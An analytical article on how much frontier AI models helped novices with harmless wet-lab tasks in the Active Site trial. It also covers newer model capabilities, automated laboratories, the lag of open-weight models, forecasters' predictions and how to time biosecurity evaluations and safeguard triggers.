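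The evidence that novices used the models badly is less direct. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). If too little use was the main problem, heavier users should have done better.

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this. For each standard deviation of additional use, the odds of passing cell culture were 1.39 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). That range runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so it doesn't show that heavier use made no difference. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. The researchers tested this only on cell culture, because too few people passed the other tasks. The models mostly gave usable instructions for cell culture, so the result is weak evidence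 about what happened on task B.

Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could show a model something that a novice would struggle to describe. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude. People who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to pass cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Either pictures did not help much with the models of the time, or people sent them mainly after something had gone wrong.

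People with more previous experience of language models did not clearly do better, which is some evidence against the idea that a lack of ordinary familiarity with chatbots held the novices back.

None of these measures shows how good the questions were. Someone can send hundreds of vague prompts, or solve a problem with one careful description. Everyone had the same four-hour lesson before the trial, so the results can't show what a month of training would have done. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether AI gives the greatest boost to experts with laboratory experience or to "AI power users" who are skilled at getting the most out of models. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti, another senior author, asks how novices can learn to get the best out of new models. Researchers could study this by randomly giving some novices much longer training with the same model.

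Better models may make part of that training unnecessary. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much less reliable than 2026 models when prompts were poorly written. A vague question that got a wrong answer in 2025 might therefore get a right one now, even if the person asking is no more skilled. So even if poor use of the models held the novices back, that barrier may not last.

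### The evidence for missing skill

Of the 29 people who got through the computer step with the right materials and the right method, 17 failed afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that hands-on work was an obstacle, although the recount that produced it also weakened the case for that explanation.

The participants' opinions are consistent with this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, even though people with models spent more time using them than on any one website. Hong and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text. People who searched YouTube more also tended to do better at cell culture, but this could be chance (odds ratio 1.45, interval 0.96 to 2.18).

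The ranking is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. It compares YouTube with each model separately, so people who found chatbots useful could have split their answers among three companies' products. It also measures which resource people valued, and that may not be the one that helped them most.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that people lost confidence partly because the models had practical shortcomings, and not only because the tasks were hard. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the advice was wrong, because people would also lose faith in a model whose correct answers they could not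 carry out.

This explanation fits cell culture less well. If hands-on skill had been the main limit on what models could add, they should have helped most with the computer step, which required no manual skill, and least with cell culture. The opposite seems to have happened. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models' advice on the computer step was often misleading.

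This comparison is the best reason to think that the models' errors limited uplift on task B. It doesn't show that manual skill was unimportant there, because cell culture may tolerate poor technique better.

### What newer models would change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the 2025 conversations. Torres also has the impression that newer models are less likely to invent the kind of plausible but wrong answers that misled his participants. If wrong advice was the main reason that models added nothing on task B, a repeat of the trial with newer models should find a larger effect. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future studies "could find greater uplift", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

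One reason for caution is that the step may not be typical of the places where novices got stuck. The team picked it after the trial's results were known, and partly because they expected models to be good at it. One of the team, Nelly Mak, also co-wrote SecureBio's article arguing that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, so the recount supports a view she already held. Still, the notebooks record what people used, so another team could check the count, and it leaves less room for interpretation than a judgment about why a conversation went wrong.

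Testing a newer model on an old problem shows what it would advise, but a novice would still have to give it the right information, trust the answer and do the laboratory work. The 17 people who failed with a workable approach show that novices can still fail when the advice is right.

Newer models still give bad advice. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's evaluators found its models overconfident and inclined to encourage unworkable ideas. One evaluator noted that Mythos, a 2026 model, proposed steps that would "guarantee failure". The evaluators were working on open-ended plans, which are much harder to get right than the choice of materials in task B. When a question has one correct solution, a developer can check the model's answer and train it to do better, but an original plan allows no such check. Errors on well-defined steps will therefore probably disappear first, and a novice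 would struggle to catch the errors that remain.

A future trial could better separate the effects of wrong advice and missing skill by adding a third group, which would do the same harmless tasks without a model, using a written guide that specialists had already checked. If this group did much better than the internet group, the novices had lacked good advice. If most still failed, correct instructions alone would not have been enough for people with eight weeks and no experience, although a model that could also diagnose mistakes as they happened might still help.

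## How quickly the answer could change

The best laboratory evidence about novices comes from the summer of 2025. Four factors may have changed the answer since then, or could change it soon: the quality of models' advice, people's skill at using models, the automation of laboratory work, and the spread of capable models that anyone can download. These factors change at different speeds, and a new model's test scores measure only the quality of its advice.

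### How far models have moved since the trial

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4 scores 126 on the index. o3, one of the strongest models available when the Active Site trial began, scores 147, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 159. Models therefore gained about 21 points in the two years before o3 and another 12 in the year after it. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

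That much general progress is still weak evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory. An index that covers many subjects can rise because models got better at mathematics and programming. Its tests also give the model well-formed questions, which a novice may not be able to write.

Two recent studies that focus on biology suggest different conclusions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. They found that researchers no longer learn anything new from many of the tasks. Recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk, so an average over all tasks would understate recent progress on them.

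The other study found that the best models still do badly at choosing the next experiment, an important part of laboratory work. In *LabBench* (separate from the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at a decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

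The scores are low partly because the company that built the test reworked any task that a model passed too easily. The test also has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each one once. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply a hint like that, but a novice usually couldn't. Better models may therefore help trained people sooner than beginners, as critics of novice trials argue.

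### Users and interfaces

People can get better at using a model without any new release. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a November 2025 survey of 150 bench scientists, 45% of whom used public AI tools through personal accounts. But ordinary familiarity with chatbots may not help much, since earlier experience with them made no clear difference in the Active Site trial.

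Tools can also improve after a model comes out. METR points out that other companies may need months to build software that makes a new model more useful, so a trial run in a model's first weeks would miss that gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need interfaces that guide them in writing questions, or augmented reality that lays instructions over what they see.

Live visual guidance would spare novices from having to describe what they don't understand. Models have improved quickly at a related skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on a test of this skill, included in Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

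Furniture is an easier subject than biology because a photograph can show a missing screw but not what is in a tube of clear liquid. The test also uses 60 still photographs from three pieces of furniture, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could watch someone work and interrupt at the right moment. The volunteers at Los Alamos found spoken and visual guidance distracting, but they used an early version. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of live guidance for laboratory novices with a 2026 model.

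### Automated laboratories

If novices fail because they lack manual skill, robots might remove that obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

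In six rounds, the system ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. According to the project's preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the autonomous laboratory designed the experiments, ran them, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses.

People still did much of the work. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that scientists at the two companies chose the problem, set the goal and decided which parts of the design to leave to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper by Michael Jewett's group, which held the previous record. The team also switched to better starting materials in that round, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.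 Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

GPT-5 designed 480 plates of experiments, and only 2 had fundamental flaws. But software had already rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, and a novice working alone has no such check.

The task also suited automation unusually well. A glowing protein shows how well a reaction has worked, and the system could get thousands of poor results and still succeed. It also didn't have to keep living cells healthy, which was one of the core tasks in the Active Site trial. OpenAI tested the method on only one protein, and says that people had to oversee improvements to the procedure and the handling of materials. It adds that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

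This kind of automation adds capacity for people who already run good laboratories, and most of the industry hasn't reached even that stage. When the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences association, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. The published shares add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have had to choose only one area. If so, the 1% counts only leaders who put the wet lab first, and others may also find AI useful there.

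Remote laboratories come closer to something an outsider could use. R&D World reports that Ginkgo opened a commercial service in March 2026 with an AI agent that takes a protocol written in plain language and immediately quotes a price for running it. A customer doesn't need equipment or manual laboratory skill, but does need a sound protocol and enough knowledge to tell whether the result is right. The company also sees the whole protocol and knows who is paying, so it can refuse the work, as a supplier of synthetic DNA can, though the protection depends on how carefully it checks.

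A much larger change would be an affordable general-purpose laboratory robot that a model could run without expert help. OpenAI's Critical threshold already covers fully automated laboratory work. The Ginkgo project showed that a 2025 model could handle much of the experimental design, but the project still needed specialists throughout.

### The spread of open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability from the public for roughly as long as this lag.

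Open-weight models have caught up with the models used in the Active Site trial, at least on the index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152, while o3 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150. These differences are within the index's margin of error, which suggests that anyone with enough computing power can now run a model about as capable as those the participants used. The trial's results are therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much the open-weight models of early 2026 would help novices, provided that the models' knowledge of biology has kept pace with their other abilities.

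That condition is uncertain because Epoch gives no separate figure for biology and the lag varies by subject. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag in computer security at six to seven months, and the lag on the furniture test was about seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says the gap on Epoch's index has ranged from three to seven months since early 2025. It also warns that such comparisons use simple, standard test conditions, without the software that developers train their models to work with.

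Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap measured at four months would be nearly eight. Some of the gap on private tests may arise because outside companies host the open models badly, according to the post.

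The same gap can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in points or months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For biology, a range of four to eight months reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but even that range is a guess based on other subjects.

### What forecasters expected

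Before the Active Site trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | People asked | Forecast, internet alone | Forecast, with models |
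|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The overall forecast for the internet group, 12%, was within the trial's margin of error. The forecast for the group with models, 27%, was much too high, and chance is unlikely to explain a miss that large. Most respondents judged fairly well how hard the work was for beginners but greatly overestimated how much a model would help.

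The virologists made a different mistake. Although they knew the work best, their forecast for novices without AI was more than four times the actual rate. Like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned, they may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. But their median forecasts with and without AI imply that models would raise success by only a third, the smallest relative gain in the table and close to the 1.32-fold gain that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks from all their data. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists predicted the effect of AI more accurately than they predicted how beginners would do without it.

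The differences between groups are also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples. Forecasters make similar mistakes outside biology. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from social science that people predicting an experiment's results tend to overestimate the size of the effect.

Estimates of the whole production pipeline also depend on specialists' judgments about each stage. If virologists can be wrong by a factor of four about harmless tasks in a stocked laboratory, a risk estimate that multiplies several such judgments could be wrong by much more. It would be sensible to include people with good forecasting records, and to show everyone the trial's actual success rates before they make their estimates.

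### From laboratory results to outbreak risk

The institute also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Respondents cut their forecasts of what novices could do in a laboratory by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, so many evidently thought the risk depended mostly on other factors.

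Their answers about hypothetical trials make this clearer. Respondents imagined a repeat in 2026 with newer models:

- If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.
- If 50% succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These answers roughly fit a simple rule in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to their success rate. Under this rule, the risk would be 0.7% if novices succeeded at five times the original rate and 1.2% at ten times. On this reading, about a third of the original risk depends on what novices can do. This interpretation is rough because medians combine the views of people who disagree, and because a large effect on novices would also suggest that models help trained people more.

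The second round of answers covered a much narrower range, which Parry and colleagues see as greater consensus. Respondents did agree more, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people often move towards the group whether or not it is right.

After learning the results, respondents expected 7% of novices with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because wrong advice on task B may have lowered the 2025 figure, and newer models make fewer of those mistakes. Parry and colleagues note that scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

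### Why trial results arrive late

The dates of the Active Site trial show how quickly laboratory evidence ages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins |
| 7 August 2025 | Participants get GPT-5, on day 28 of 39 |
| 18 August 2025 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1, on day 35 |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends |
| 18 February 2026 | Active Site publishes the results |
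| 19 February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The results appeared ten months after o3's release and six months after the laboratory work ended. By then, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's index. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the day after the results, scored 9 points higher.

Some of the delay comes from doing the work properly. Blind judging takes time, and an advisory board considered the risks of publishing before it gave permission. Adding new models partway through kept the trial more up to date but made its results harder to interpret. Participants had GPT-5 for less than a third of the sessions, so the trial provides almost no evidence about GPT-5 on its own.

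Trials take months even without laboratory work. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a computer security trial of about the same size (157 participants) that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

### Keeping the evidence current

METR's proposal for about two trials a year would shorten the gap between a model's release and the evidence about it. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model on people already recruited is fairly cheap. METR also suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new people as new models appeared. A continuous trial would also accumulate internet-only participants. After four rounds of the same size there would be about 300, which would roughly halve the margin of error on the baseline, provided the internet had not changed much.

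Researchers could run cheaper tests between laboratory trials. They can give each new model the questions that the 2025 models got wrong, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images that older tests leave out. Such tests can produce results soon after a model is ready, but they don't involve novices. Researchers will know how far to trust them only after at least one more laboratory trial, when they can check whether novices succeed more often with higher-scoring models. A useful compromise would be to have novices do only the computer-based steps of a harmless project, which would test their questions as well as the model's answers.

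Both approaches would be more useful if developers said in advance what result would make them act. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because recent filters probably took months to develop. Developers could use the institute's hypothetical questions to set the threshold for acting, since the questions link each possible trial result to a level of risk.

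Whoever sets a trigger must also decide where the burden of proof lies. If a developer acts only when a trial finds a statistically significant gain, a small trial will often miss a real one. A more cautious rule would require action unless the trial could rule out a gain of, say, 15 percentage points. The 2025 trial would not have required action under this rule, because its plausible range ended at about 7 points. A trial too small to rule out a 15-point gain would require action, which would give developers a reason to pay for larger trials.

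METR accepts that its schedule works only when a developer can reverse a release, or at least tighten the safeguards afterwards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the evidence has to come before its release, from a closed model of similar ability. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four months on average, according to Epoch. A trial that began on the day a closed model came out, and took two months in the laboratory and two months of analysis, would finish just as open-weight models caught up. If the lag in biology is closer to eight months, policymakers would have about four months to respond. Active Site's results came ten months after o3, which would be too late in either case.
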